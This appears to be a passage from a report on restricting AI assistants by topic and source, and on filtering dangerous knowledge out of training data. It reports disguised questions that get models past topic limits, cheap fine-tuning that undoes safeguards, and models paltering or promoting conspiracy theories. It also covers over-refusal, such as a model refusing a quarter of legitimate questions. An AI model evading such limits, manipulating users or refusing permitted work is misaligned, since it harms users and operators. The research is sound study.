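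Yunis and colleagues also found that fine-tuning and preference training altered the model's states only towards the end of the prompt, while circuit breakers altered them throughout. The researchers think this is why circuit breakers held up better against adversarial prompts. But circuit breakers were hard to tune, and a slightly different number of training steps could change the results a lot. The researchers recommended fine-tuning or a probe for most purposes.

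### Gates that read the model's activity

A probe restricts requests without changing the model. It is a small classifier that uses the model's internal states while the model processes a request to accept or refuse that request. The probe in the table was the best at refusing unfamiliar requests, but it also refused 19% of the requests it should have accepted.

That probe needed examples of unwanted requests, and a tax firm can't list everything that isn't tax. Shaheen and Mendelson (2026), in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, built a gate that learns only from examples of the wanted subject. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which people can describe in words, such as "terms related to business acquisitions". At each layer of the model, the gate keeps the ten most active features. From the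 in-domain examples, it then estimates how likely feature $j$ is to be active at one layer when feature $i$ was active at the layer before:

$$p(j\mid i)=\frac{C(i,j)+\alpha}{N(i)+\alpha D}.$$

Here $C(i,j)$ counts the examples in which the pair occurred, $N(i)$ is the total for all pairs that start with $i$, $D$ is the number of features, and $\alpha$ is a constant that keeps unseen pairs from having zero probability. A new text's score is the average of $-\log p(j\mid i)$ over its pairs. A high score means the model is processing the text in a way that is unusual for the subject, and the gate rejects the text.

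The gate worked fairly well for broad subjects and badly for narrow ones. When set to catch 95% of off-topic texts, a gate built on a small Gemma model also rejected between 3% and 51% of on-topic news articles, depending on the subject. On a set of user requests with 150 specific purposes, it rejected 83% of the on-topic requests. A larger Gemma model reduced that to 48%, which would still make a product unusable. An existing method, which compares the model with a copy fine-tuned on the subject, did much better when the off-topic texts were very different from the on-topic ones.

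Some of the gate's mistakes are debatable. When trained on business news, it let through an article headed "Intel Posts Higher Profit", which the dataset labels as science and technology. Subjects overlap, and a better classifier won't change that. For example, a question about whether to sell a house before or after retiring involves tax, pensions and family plans.

Other researchers change a model's internal activity as well as reading it. *Steering to Say No* (2026) does this to make image-and-text models refuse questions outside a chosen scope. It measures both correct and mistaken refusals, because pushing a model towards refusing can easily increase both.

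### OffTopicEval

*OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025), the largest test of topic restriction, covers the easiest method, the system prompt. The researchers wrote prompts for 21 single-purpose assistants, such as one for bank customers and one for booking hotels. Each prompt lists what the assistant may do, what it must refuse and what to reply when it refuses. They ran the assistants on 20 open-weight models, which anyone can download, and six closed ones.

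Each assistant got 50 on-topic questions and 3,351 off-topic ones. The off-topic questions came from a collection of exam questions on subjects like astronomy and prehistory. Each assistant also got disguised versions of them, which most models refused far less often. The undisguised off-topic questions were the same for every assistant and included some on nutrition and clinical knowledge, so a few may have been less clearly off-topic for the assistant that helps patients prepare for appointments.

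The score combines the share of proper questions the model accepts, $A$, with the share of off-topic questions it refuses, $R$. It is their harmonic mean:

$$\text{score}=\frac{2AR}{A+R}.$$

An assistant that refuses everything scores 0, and so does one that answers everything. An ordinary average would give each of them 50. $R$ is itself the average of the refusal rates for plain and disguised questions. GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, accepted 99.32% of proper questions and refused 80.42% of the plain off-topic questions and 35.82% of the disguised ones. So

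$$R=\frac{80.42+35.82}{2}=58.12,\qquad \text{score}=\frac{2\times 99.32\times 58.12}{99.32+58.12}\approx 73.33.$$

| Model | Proper questions accepted | Plain off-topic refused | Disguised off-topic refused | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.81% | 95.14% | 95.24% | 97.45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.76% | 99.90% | 99.19% | 97.09 |
| GPT-5 | 99.05% | 98.38% | 63.35% | 89.04 |
| Mistral 24B (open) | 73.14% | 99.91% | 76.44% | 79.96 |
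| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.67% | 98.86% | 37.32% | 79.90 |
| Qwen-3 235B (open) | 99.05% | 99.32% | 28.70% | 77.77 |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.76% | 97.62% | 92.68% | 77.07 |
| GPT-OSS 120B (open) | 99.32% | 80.42% | 35.82% | 73.33 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.90% | 7.90% | 77.96% | 60.05 |
| Llama-3.1 8B (open) | 99.52% | 25.47% | 1.62% | 23.84 |

The table gives the English results for all six closed models and four of the open ones. The best closed models of 2025 already scored near the top of the scale, and their makers have since replaced them. A company that builds on a leading model can probably now keep it on topic reasonably well with a well-written prompt. The cheaper models, which companies often prefer for customer service, were much less reliable.

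The score weights disguised and plain questions equally, which makes sense if the worry is people trying to get round the limit, but most customers aren't trying to. Without the disguised questions, Qwen-3 235B would score 99.2, and GPT-OSS 120B (88.9) and Mistral 24B (84.5) would swap places.

### The cost of refusing proper questions

Nearly any bank would prefer GPT-OSS to Mistral 24B, even though Mistral has the best score of any open model in the main comparison. Mistral refused more than a quarter of the on-topic questions. Suppose a bank's customers ask 1,000 questions a day, 950 about banking and 50 undisguised questions about something else. At the rates in the table, Mistral would refuse about 255 banking questions and answer almost none of the off-topic ones. GPT-OSS would refuse six or seven banking questions and answer about ten of the off-topic ones.

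Stricter prompts made Mistral refuse more proper questions. Lei and colleagues divided the system prompt into eight parts and added them one at a time. With only the first part, Mistral accepted 91% of proper questions and refused 89% of plain off-topic ones. With all eight, it refused nearly every off-topic question but accepted only 72% of proper ones. Llama-3.3 70B's acceptance of proper questions fell much less, from 99.5% to 96%, while its refusal of plain off-topic ones rose from 18% to 71%.

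The researchers also tried adding a reminder after each question, telling the model to go back to the system prompt before deciding whether to answer. This nearly fixed the problem for Llama-3.3, which refused 98% of plain and 85% of disguised off-topic questions and still accepted 98% of proper ones. But Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's acceptance of proper questions fell from 97% to 57%. Mistral improved in English, but its acceptance of proper questions in Hindi fell from 67% to 19%, which a company testing only in English would have missed.

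Fine-tuning had the opposite problem. Lei and colleagues trained two models on 2,000 examples from ten assistants, half of which paired an off-topic question with a fixed refusal. Qwen-3 4B then refused only 3% of plain off-topic questions, down from 60%. Yunis and colleagues had much more success with fine-tuning, perhaps because they trained each model for one fixed scope, while Lei and colleagues wanted a model that could follow whichever scope the prompt set.

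A wrongly refused user may simply give up. *Carolina Guide* (2026), which describes a university policy assistant, calls these "dead-end refusals" and says they happen when a legitimate question contains a forbidden term. The assistant's software searches the policies for related material and offers the student a reworded question to click on. The designers haven't yet tested whether this helps. Anthropic's guidance for Claude makes the general point that "unhelpfulness is never trivially" safe. The bank's 255 customers would probably agree, though Anthropic has a commercial reason to think so because it sells a general assistant.

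### Does an off-topic answer mean the assistant is unsafe?

Lei and colleagues measure what they call "operational safety". In their view, an assistant that answers a forbidden but harmless question "has fundamentally lost control", and its other safeguards may fail too.

One objection is that many off-topic answers are harmless. If a bank's assistant tells a customer which planet has the most moons, the bank has wasted a fraction of a cent. Refusing an on-topic question, such as how to freeze a stolen card, could do real damage. Some off-topic answers are riskier. Chua and colleagues mention chatbots that give medical or legal advice by accident, and a bank's assistant would have no drug leaflet to draw on if someone asked about a dose. But most of the questions in *OffTopicEval* are harmless.

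The best reason to worry about an off-topic answer is that it shows the operator's limits don't hold. The prompt that keeps the bank's assistant to banking also tells it not to ask for PINs or give investment advice. If the model ignores one of these instructions, the bank has less reason to trust it to follow the others.

I think this reply is right, but it only gives a reason to test the other instructions and doesn't show that they fail. Developers put far more effort into training models to refuse harmful requests than to refuse astronomy questions, so a model could easily be good at one and bad at the other. Llama-3.1 8B seems to be an example. It has one of the lowest scores in *OffTopicEval*, yet when Indira Saravanan and Fraser asked five small models harmful questions without giving them documents, it gave the fewest correct answers. Gemma-3 12B was somewhat better than Llama at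 refusing off-topic questions but four times as likely to answer the harmful ones.

Lei and colleagues have some evidence that one failure leads to others. They set up each model as a human resources assistant and had it answer one disguised off-topic question before they asked it a plain one. Llama-3.3 70B's refusal rate on the plain questions fell from 99.6% to 53%, and Phi-4's fell from 88% to 59%. Mistral's and Gemma's hardly changed, so the effect depends on the model. The experiment covers only the topic limit. Nobody checked whether the same models became more willing to ask an employee for a password, which would be a much better test of the claim about lost control.

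If a bank gives its assistant no access to accounts, the assistant can't move money, however badly it follows its prompt.

### The Air Canada chatbot

Lei and colleagues suggest that off-topic answers might be an early sign of costly failures, and they give the Air Canada case as an example of such a failure. It is an odd example because the chatbot's answer was on topic.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the date on their ticket, but its answer linked to a page saying that the airline doesn't give the discount after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets to Toronto and back, applied in time, and learned that the page was correct.

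In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages. Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told people. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether from a chatbot or an ordinary page.

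The ruling doesn't show that a language model hallucinated. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, and the conversation took place a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the answer may well have come from a script. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada a misrepresentation by an AI chatbot* (2024), a lawyer's commentary, treats the decision as a small step beyond earlier law on pre-programmed tools.

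Whatever technology the chatbot used, a topic restriction would not have helped. An airline's chatbot is meant to answer questions about bereavement fares, so even a perfect filter would have let this one through. Restricting the chatbot to the airline's current policy pages might have worked, since the right answer was one click away, although the legal research tools in the Stanford study sometimes misstated what the right page said.

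The link didn't protect the airline either. The Civil Resolution Tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a company's website against another, whereas the court in *Farris* expected a lawyer to check what an AI tool had written.

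## Manipulation and the choice of sources

Air Canada's chatbot seems to have misled Jake Moffatt by accident. A company that wanted to mislead its customers could do so without its assistant ever saying anything false.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding. Rational persuasion, by contrast, uses honest arguments so that the person sincerely accepts the conclusion. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) similarly defines manipulation as deliberately bypassing or weakening the listener's scrutiny, whereas honest persuasion succeeds only if the evidence withstands that scrutiny.

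Neither definition draws a sharp line, and *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) notes that many conversations contain both kinds of influence. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) describes two cases that don't fit the idea that manipulation bypasses reason. Charm can manipulate people without bypassing their reasoning. People also often accept testimony without reasoning about it because they trust the source, and this is usually harmless. Readers trust a newspaper's chatbot in much the same way, so it matters a lot whether the people who chose its sources deserve that trust.

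Suppose a drug company offers a free assistant to people with back pain and wants them to choose its painkiller. The company could manipulate them in three ways.

| Route | Example | Does restricting sources block it? | Does restricting topics block it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented claims | A trial that never took place | Mostly, if the assistant keeps to its documents | No |
| Slanted selection of true claims | Only the trials in which the drug did well | No, if the company picks the documents | No |
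| Flattery and emotional attachment | Praise for the patient's judgment, then advice "as a friend" | No | Partly, by ruling out personal conversation |

### Two faithful assistants

Suppose 20 towns have closed their centres to cars, and shop takings rose in 12 and fell in eight. Before another town votes on doing the same, each campaign launches an assistant. The supporters' assistant answers only from reports on the 12 towns where takings rose, and the opponents' assistant only from reports on the other eight. Every report is true, and both assistants convey their reports accurately.

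A voter asks what happened to shops in other towns. The supporters' assistant replies that takings rose in all 12 towns in its documents, while the opponents' assistant replies that takings fell in all eight towns in its own. Both answers would get full marks for faithfulness, correctness and citations.

Now suppose the voter started with no opinion and takes the reports for a fair sample. A standard rule, due to Laplace, says that if takings rose in $s$ of $n$ towns, the estimated chance of a rise in the next one is

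$$\frac{s+1}{n+2}.$$

The supporters' assistant leads the voter to an estimate of 13/14, or 93%, and the opponents' assistant to 1/10, or 10%. With all 20 reports, the estimate would be 13/22, or 59%.

A faithfulness score can't show that a report is missing from the corpus. A label saying that the Yes campaign chose the documents would help a careful voter, but the campaign has little reason to add one. A voter who consulted both assistants would learn about all 20 towns, though most people would probably use only the one their own side recommended.

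The campaigns can do this just by choosing the files, without training or tampering with a model. The slant can also arise by accident, as in the scandal-heavy archives that Latanya Sweeney warned about.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on political persuasion by chatbots. In these experiments, 76,977 UK adults talked with one of 19 models for an average of nine minutes. The models argued for set positions on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position on a 100-point scale, and the researchers compared their ratings after the conversation with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

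The researchers randomly assigned the models one of eight strategies. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence worked best, shifting opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Reframing the issue in moral terms did worse than the plain instruction, and tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average. Each extra checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Differences in the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all conditions.

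An AI fact-checker, which the researchers validated against professionals, rated 81% of the claims accurate. But the models were less accurate when they had instructions to rely on facts:

| Share of claims rated accurate | Facts-and-evidence strategy | Other strategies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (March 2025 version) | 62% | 78% |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 72% | 82% |

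After accounting for the total number of claims, the researchers found no sign that inaccurate claims added to persuasiveness. They also told one model to fabricate information, and it became no more persuasive, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised its share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Perhaps a model pushed to produce more facts runs out of accurate ones.

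Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) then compared newer models with human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. The models beat 56 elite competitive debaters by 4.6 points, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and researched them in advance. When the researchers cut the AI's replies from about 294 words to 55 and slowed them to human speed, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Participants were very poor at detecting inaccuracy. Their sense that a persuader had lied or made things up had a correlation of only 0.05 with the share of its claims that were inaccurate.

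The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later.

None of these experiments confined the persuader to a fixed corpus, so we can only infer how their results apply to source-restricted assistants. Good documents should reduce false claims but may not reduce persuasion much, because true claims seem to persuade about as well as false ones, and a newspaper's archive contains far more than 37 claims about most political issues. An assistant with a very small corpus might run out of claims, and a strict limit on answer length might reduce persuasion more than either good documents or a small corpus.

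An operator may not have to tell its assistant to persuade anyone. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) reports experiments with 2,193 Americans in which models argued against conspiracy theories that the participants believed. The models reduced belief about as much when told to inform as when told to persuade, as long as they still gave relevant facts and counterarguments. Taking away the facts and evidence was the only change that substantially weakened the effect. Halving the length of the replies did not. This seems to conflict with the debating result, but the limit in the debating study was much tighter and also slowed the AI down. If the result carries over, a campaign could fill a corpus with favourable documents and give its assistant an innocent instruction to inform voters.

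Topic restrictions offer little help here, because the conversations in these studies already kept to one issue. In another experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 had the single job of raising money for Save the Children from people with a £1 bonus to spend. It raised 21 pence more per person than a conversation about something else did, and professional fundraisers raised 7 pence more.

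### Misleading people with true claims

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing the two faithful assistants. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and GPT-4o argued for or against it. In one version of the experiment, the researchers told the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments.

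| | No truth instruction | Truth instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in belief when the model argued for the theory | 11.9 points | 4.6 points |
| Fall in belief when it argued against | 12.9 points | 11.0 points |
| False claims when arguing for the theory | 22.8% | 5.9% |

The instruction cut the model's ability to mislead by roughly two-thirds and barely reduced its ability to correct. Part of the drop came from the model failing to promote the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was instructed to, often because it started presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. When it did argue for the theory, it kept 64% of its usual effect, mostly by picking suggestive facts and leaving out context. The researchers call this use of true statements to mislead "paltering".

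A curated corpus could protect people less than this instruction did. GPT-4o could draw on everything it had learned, including the evidence against the theory. An assistant restricted to one side's documents could produce such evidence only by breaking its restriction and answering from memory. Most of the theories in the experiment were also false, which limits how many facts anyone can find in their favour, whereas both sides of an ordinary political dispute can find plenty.

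The underlying model still matters. When the researchers told four newer models to promote conspiracy theories and allowed them to invent evidence, GPT-5.2 complied in only 21% of conversations, while the other three did so in 88% to 97%. A model like GPT-5.2 might also resist a slanted corpus, but the experiment didn't test that. After a second conversation that rebutted the false claims, participants believed the theories less than they had at the start. Rebutting a misleading selection of true claims could be harder, because a fact-checker would find nothing false to flag.

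### Flattery and attachment

An assistant can flatter users even if its sources are restricted. It could take every medical claim from an approved guideline and still tell each patient how wisely they are managing their condition. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) lists excessive agreeableness among the ways chatbots can shift people's views without their noticing.

There is little evidence for this in short conversations. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), 266 people discussed controversial topics, some of them with a chatbot. Their opinions barely changed, while the chatbot's moved towards theirs, and moved further when it had personal information about them. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) reports that 59% of participants changed their opinion after talking to a chatbot that always disagreed with them, compared with 33% for one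 that always agreed and 31% for a balanced one. The study had only 83 participants, so the difference between the agreeing and disagreeing chatbots could be due to chance.

A fixed corpus might make an assistant less inclined to drift towards the user's views, because its documents don't change. A topic restriction might do more to prevent attachment, because it's hard to become close to an assistant that discusses only tax. Both suggestions are guesses. Attachment presumably takes weeks or months to form, and these studies measured much shorter exchanges. Francisca Skoknic co-founded LaBot, a Chilean newsroom chatbot that gave only answers written by journalists. She told GIJN that chatbots can create an emotional connection "very different than with news".

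### Who chooses the sources

Curators have interests of their own. OpenEvidence, the assistant for doctors, is free to use and sells advertising to drug companies, according to MedCity News (2026). Sacra, an investment research firm, estimated in 2025 that advertisers paid OpenEvidence $70 to $150 per thousand views, compared with $5 to $15 on a typical social network. The higher price suggests that advertisers place a high value on reaching doctors while they are deciding on a treatment.

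In its advertising policy, OpenEvidence promises an "impenetrable separation" between advertisements and answers, and says the two run on unconnected systems. It also reserves the right to change the policy at any time. EBSCO's *Are physicians easy prey?* cites a medical journal editors' rule against selling advertisements "intended to be juxtaposed with editorial content on the same product". EBSCO sells a rival clinical tool, so it has a reason to complain, but the rule is sensible.

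None of this is evidence that an advertiser has changed an answer. A drug company could influence the answers without buying an advertisement, by publishing more studies that favour its product. Separating advertisements from answers wouldn't keep those studies out of the corpus. Sacra also reports that OpenEvidence made content deals in 2025 with *The New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA*. These are excellent journals, but if an assistant can read one publisher's full articles and only the abstracts of another's, it may rely more on the first publisher because of a content deal. Checking that the citations are real wouldn't reveal this preference.

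Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network, has a search tool that runs on technology from the AI company Perplexity. For Axios' *Truth Social's Perplexity search comes with Trump-friendly media sources* (2025), a reporter asked the tool and Perplexity's own website the same seven questions. Fox News was the most common source, or the only one, in all seven of Truth Social's answers, but most of the answers were similar on both sites. That is mildly reassuring, although most of the questions were about basic facts, such as what happened on January 6, 2021, and the choice of sources probably matters more for questions about how to interpret the facts. When Columbia Journalism Review later asked the tool for the latest news on the Iran war, the tool cited ten sources, all from Fox News.

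General models have this problem too. Renée DiResta's *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities* describes the political fight over which sources Wikipedia accepts as partly a fight over chatbots' answers, because chatbots draw on Wikipedia. Hackenburg and his co-authors warn that AI companies could gain power by deciding which positions their models will argue for, even if everyone has equal access to the models. A market of many restricted assistants would at least divide that power among many curators, though less so in a profession where one product dominates. According to Sacra, OpenEvidence reaches 40% of American doctors.

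### Tests of voting advice

Before the Dutch election of October 2025, the country's data protection authority compared four general chatbots with two established online voting guides. *AP warns* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025) reports that the chatbots ranked either the PVV or GroenLinks-PvdA first in over 56% of cases. They almost never recommended some other parties, even to users whose views matched those parties exactly. The authority asked AI companies to stop their chatbots from giving voting advice, which would be a topic restriction.

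A newer model did better but had a similar flaw. In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, Atkinson and Saproza (2026) had Gemini 3 Flash advise 6,022 German survey respondents based on their policy views. Following the advice would have brought most of them closer to a party that shared those views. But the model suggested the far-right AfD about 1.5 times as often as a standard calculation did, and it hardly ever suggested Die Linke or the BSW.

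Restricting the sources didn't solve the problem in Germany either. *A Cautionary Tale About "Neutrally" Informative AI Tools* (Dormuth, Franke and colleagues, 2025) tested two assistants that used RAG to answer from party manifestos, and compared their answers with the parties' own positions on 38 statements. One assistant, Wahl.Chat, differed from the parties in 25% of cases and gave the opposite position in 5.5%. The other, WAHLWEISE, differed in 54%. That figure somewhat overstates its errors, because the researchers counted replies such as "not enough context" as neutral, and a manifesto may not mention every issue. But WAHLWEISE also reported that the SPD had no clear position on military aid to Ukraine, although the party's manifesto explicitly supported it.

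The parties' own positions came from the Wahl-O-Mat, an official voting guide that uses no language model. Each party receives the statements in advance and answers them itself. This avoids the problem of the two campaigns' assistants, because every side supplies its own part of the corpus and voters see all the answers together.

### Auditing a corpus

A defender of restricted assistants can reply that a slanted corpus is easier to expose than a slanted general model. If the operator publishes a fixed list of documents, an auditor can compare it with an independent list of existing documents. In the town example, the auditor would notice that eight of the 20 towns were missing, add their reports, ask the question again and see the answer change from "all 12" to "12 of 20". Nobody can run this check on a general model's training data. Hackenburg and colleagues list the amount of training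 text as about 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3 and unknown for GPT-4o.

This is a real advantage, though few products are set up to provide it. The auditor needs to see the corpus, but a company may regard its list of sources as a trade secret. OpenEvidence says it searches tens of millions of documents, so an auditor could count and sample them but not read them all. The search software also selects which documents get used, and it could keep a report from being used even though it is in the corpus. Other parts of the product can also change while the corpus stays fixed. Dormuth and colleagues couldn't reproduce all their results when they repeated some tests a few days later, particularly for Wahl.Chat, which also used live web search.

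Outsiders can also slant a corpus by getting altered documents into it. *FlippedRAG* (2025) examines this risk for questions of opinion. An operator that keeps dated copies of the corpus can at least find out what changed.

General models can also be checked. The Dutch authority detected the chatbots' bias just by comparing questions with answers. An open corpus makes it easier to find the cause of a bias and remove it, if somebody looks. Doctors who use OpenEvidence may not look very often. According to an NBC report quoted in Gizmodo's *Your Doctor Is Most Likely Consulting This Free AI Chatbot, Report Says*, most of the doctors interviewed said they open the source links only when a result is unexpected. They would therefore probably not check a slanted answer that agreed with what they already thought.

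## Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model

Reading every document in an assistant's corpus would not tell an auditor everything the assistant could say, because the model can also use what it learned in training. On most subjects that knowledge is harmless or useful. But some developers now try to keep models from learning about a few subjects at all, such as biological weapons and breaking into computer networks.

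### Never learned, declines, lacks the document

Suppose someone asks the hospital's leaflet assistant how to make a chemical weapon and gets no useful answer. The model may never have learned the chemistry, or it may have learned it but either decline to explain it or reply that the leaflets don't cover the subject.

Models trained only on old text are a harmless example of keeping knowledge out of a model by never teaching it. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) describes Talkie, a model trained only on English text published before 1930. Unless later text slipped into its training data, Talkie never learned about the transistor. Telling a modern model to behave as if it were 1930 is much less reliable, because its later knowledge still affects its answers. An instruction to use only the supplied leaflets has the same weakness.

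Text meant to be excluded sometimes gets into the training data. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks for this with questions about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. If a model whose training text supposedly ends in 1913 can answer questions about the 1950s, some later text has probably leaked in.

When a model writes out its reasoning, the reasoning can include information that the model then leaves out of its answer. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the reasoning of DeepSeek, a Chinese model, with its final answers to sensitive questions.

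| State | What could undo it |
|---|---|
| Never learned | Further training on the subject, or a document that explains it |
| Knows but declines | A cleverly worded request, or a little further training |
| Lacks the document | A new document, or an answer from memory |

Restricting an assistant's sources gives only "lacks the document". To get "never learned", a developer has to change the training data.

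### How data filtering works

Later studies of data filtering build on an experiment that O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) reported in *Deep Ignorance*. They wanted a model that knew ordinary biology but little that could help someone make a biological weapon. To keep the work safe, they used related but fairly harmless specialist biology as a stand-in for the dangerous knowledge.

They first used a language model to pick out key terms from 24,453 documents on the unwanted subjects, then searched all the training text for those terms with software. They kept documents with fewer than two of the terms, about 92% of the total, without further checks.

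A small classifier then checked the documents that the word list had flagged. It estimated how likely each one was to contain the unwanted knowledge, and the software dropped any that scored above a threshold. For example, the word list might flag a news story about food poisoning because it mentions pathogens and names a bacterium, but the classifier should keep it. Running the classifier took 0.83% as much computation as training the model.

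The researchers then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), on 550 billion tokens of text. For the strictest version, they skipped the classifier and removed every document the word list had flagged, 8% of those in the main phase of training and 9% in the final phase.

A model can beat chance on the standard multiple-choice test for this subject without any knowledge of it, because always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, whereas random guessing scores 25%. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model rates each answer separately. The filtered models scored about the same as chance on that version. Their general knowledge was no worse than the unfiltered model's.

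### Teaching the subject back

Once a company publishes a model's weights (its parameters), anyone can train it further. O'Brien and colleagues tried to undo their own filtering by fine-tuning the models on the removed subject for 10,000 steps, using about 300 million tokens. Each step changes the model's parameters slightly in response to a small batch of text. The filtering withstood fine-tuning for more than ten times as long as safeguards added after training, which typically fail within a few hundred steps.

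In another test, fine-tuning the models on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breakers, a method that scrambles a model's internal states on unwanted requests, but the filtered models learned nothing about the removed subject. A hospital that fine-tuned an open model on its own paperwork could therefore accidentally remove some safeguards, but probably not the protection that comes from filtering.

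Ten thousand steps of training can be inexpensive. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that reversing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would cost under $100 in computing for someone who already had suitable text and the skill to use it. In the paper's experiments on models that predict protein sequences, restoring what filtering had removed cost at most about $80.

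O'Brien and colleagues accept that the computing is cheap but argue that obtaining the text is the main obstacle for an attacker. The collection they used and its test questions cost over $200,000 to produce. An attacker wouldn't need the test questions, so that figure probably overstates an attacker's cost for the text, but dangerous text should also be harder to collect than the harmless text they used in its place.

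The main limit of filtering is that a model can still use a document it is given about a subject it never learned. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked the models each one with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. Adding circuit breakers largely prevented this, but no combination of safeguards withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied document.

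O'Brien and colleagues designed the questions to be trivial for a non-expert who has the abstract, so the test shows only that a filtered model can still answer simple questions about a text it is given. It doesn't show that the model could turn a paper into a working plan, which might take a lot of background knowledge that filtering had removed. The researchers also point out that a person with the same search tool could read the documents without the model's help.

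Filtering also seems to work better on facts than on behaviour. Models trained without toxic text have sometimes been easier to provoke into harmful answers. The researchers suggest that a model needs precise information from a few documents to answer a technical question, but needs no special knowledge to be rude or to go along with a bad request. If so, filtering would do little to prevent the flattery and slanted persuasion described in the previous section.

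### Filtering words instead of documents

A model can learn from fragments, as when GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some basic French from occasional French phrases in English documents. Dropping every document with a suspicious phrase would waste a lot of good text, so Rathi and Radford removed individual tokens instead in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026). They tried to keep medicine, again a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, out of a model while preserving biology.

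One version left the medical words in the training text but didn't train the model to predict them. The more effective version replaced those words with a blank marker.

To measure the effect, the researchers used loss, a score for how badly a model predicts text. Let $L_f(C)$ be the loss on medical text of a filtered model trained with computing power $C$, and $L_0(C')$ the loss of an unfiltered model trained with $C'$. The slowdown is

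$$\frac{C}{C'}\quad\text{where}\quad L_0(C')=L_f(C).$$

For the largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, replacing tokens gave a slowdown of more than 7,000, meaning that the filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered one trained with a seven-thousandth of the computing power. Dropping whole documents gave a slowdown of only about 30. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored close to chance. They did slightly worse than unfiltered models in biology and no worse in other subjects.

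A model that lacks knowledge of a subject may still try to answer questions about it, so a developer would also want it to decline them. One filtered model wrote that "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". Rathi and Radford found that, after the same refusal training, models trained with medical tokens replaced refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of other questions.

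In November 2026, Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, added another layer. They filtered out medical documents and then used some of them to train the model in the wrong direction. In simplified form, ordinary training changes the parameters $\theta$ to reduce the loss on the text that remains:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,\nabla\ell_{\text{kept}}(\theta).$$

After every 50 such steps, DETER takes one that increases the loss on medical text:

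$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+c\,\eta\,\nabla\ell_{\text{medical}}(\theta).$$

Here $\eta$ sets the step size and $c$ sets the suppression strength. In a model with about a billion parameters, an attacker needed 20 times as much medical text to match the loss of an unfiltered model. This left the model somewhat worse at biology than document filtering alone did, but better than token filtering did.

The attacker needed 2.09 million tokens instead of 0.10 million, about twenty times as many, but that is still a small amount, perhaps a few hundred research papers. Both figures are far below the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, partly because the tests differ. Glarou and Jaggi stopped counting when the model could predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model, but at that point it still did worse than an unfiltered model on medical questions. By the end of their longest attack, however,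 DETER had lost its advantage over token filtering on those questions.

### Knowledge behind a gate

A company that keeps its model on its own servers can leave dangerous knowledge in and control who gets to use it. Lee, Han and Yun (2026) describe one way to do this, Token Inoculation, in *Mark, Don't Erase*. They placed a special marker before hazardous sentences in additional training text. They then trained the model to answer hazardous questions when the marker came just before the answer, and to refuse the same questions when it didn't. Only the company's software can put the marker in that position.

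On a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, this cut accuracy on hazardous biology questions from 79.2% to 17.9%. The model's average on general and biology exam questions fell from 79.7% to 74.2%. Ordinary refusal training cut hazardous accuracy further, to 1.9%, but lowered the exam average to 47.9%, largely because the model refused too often. Typing the marker into a question didn't help users, and the model refused slightly more often when they tried it.

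The gate still blocked many legitimate questions. When the model had to write its own answers, it refused 88% of the hazardous questions and 30% of the harmless questions about virology.

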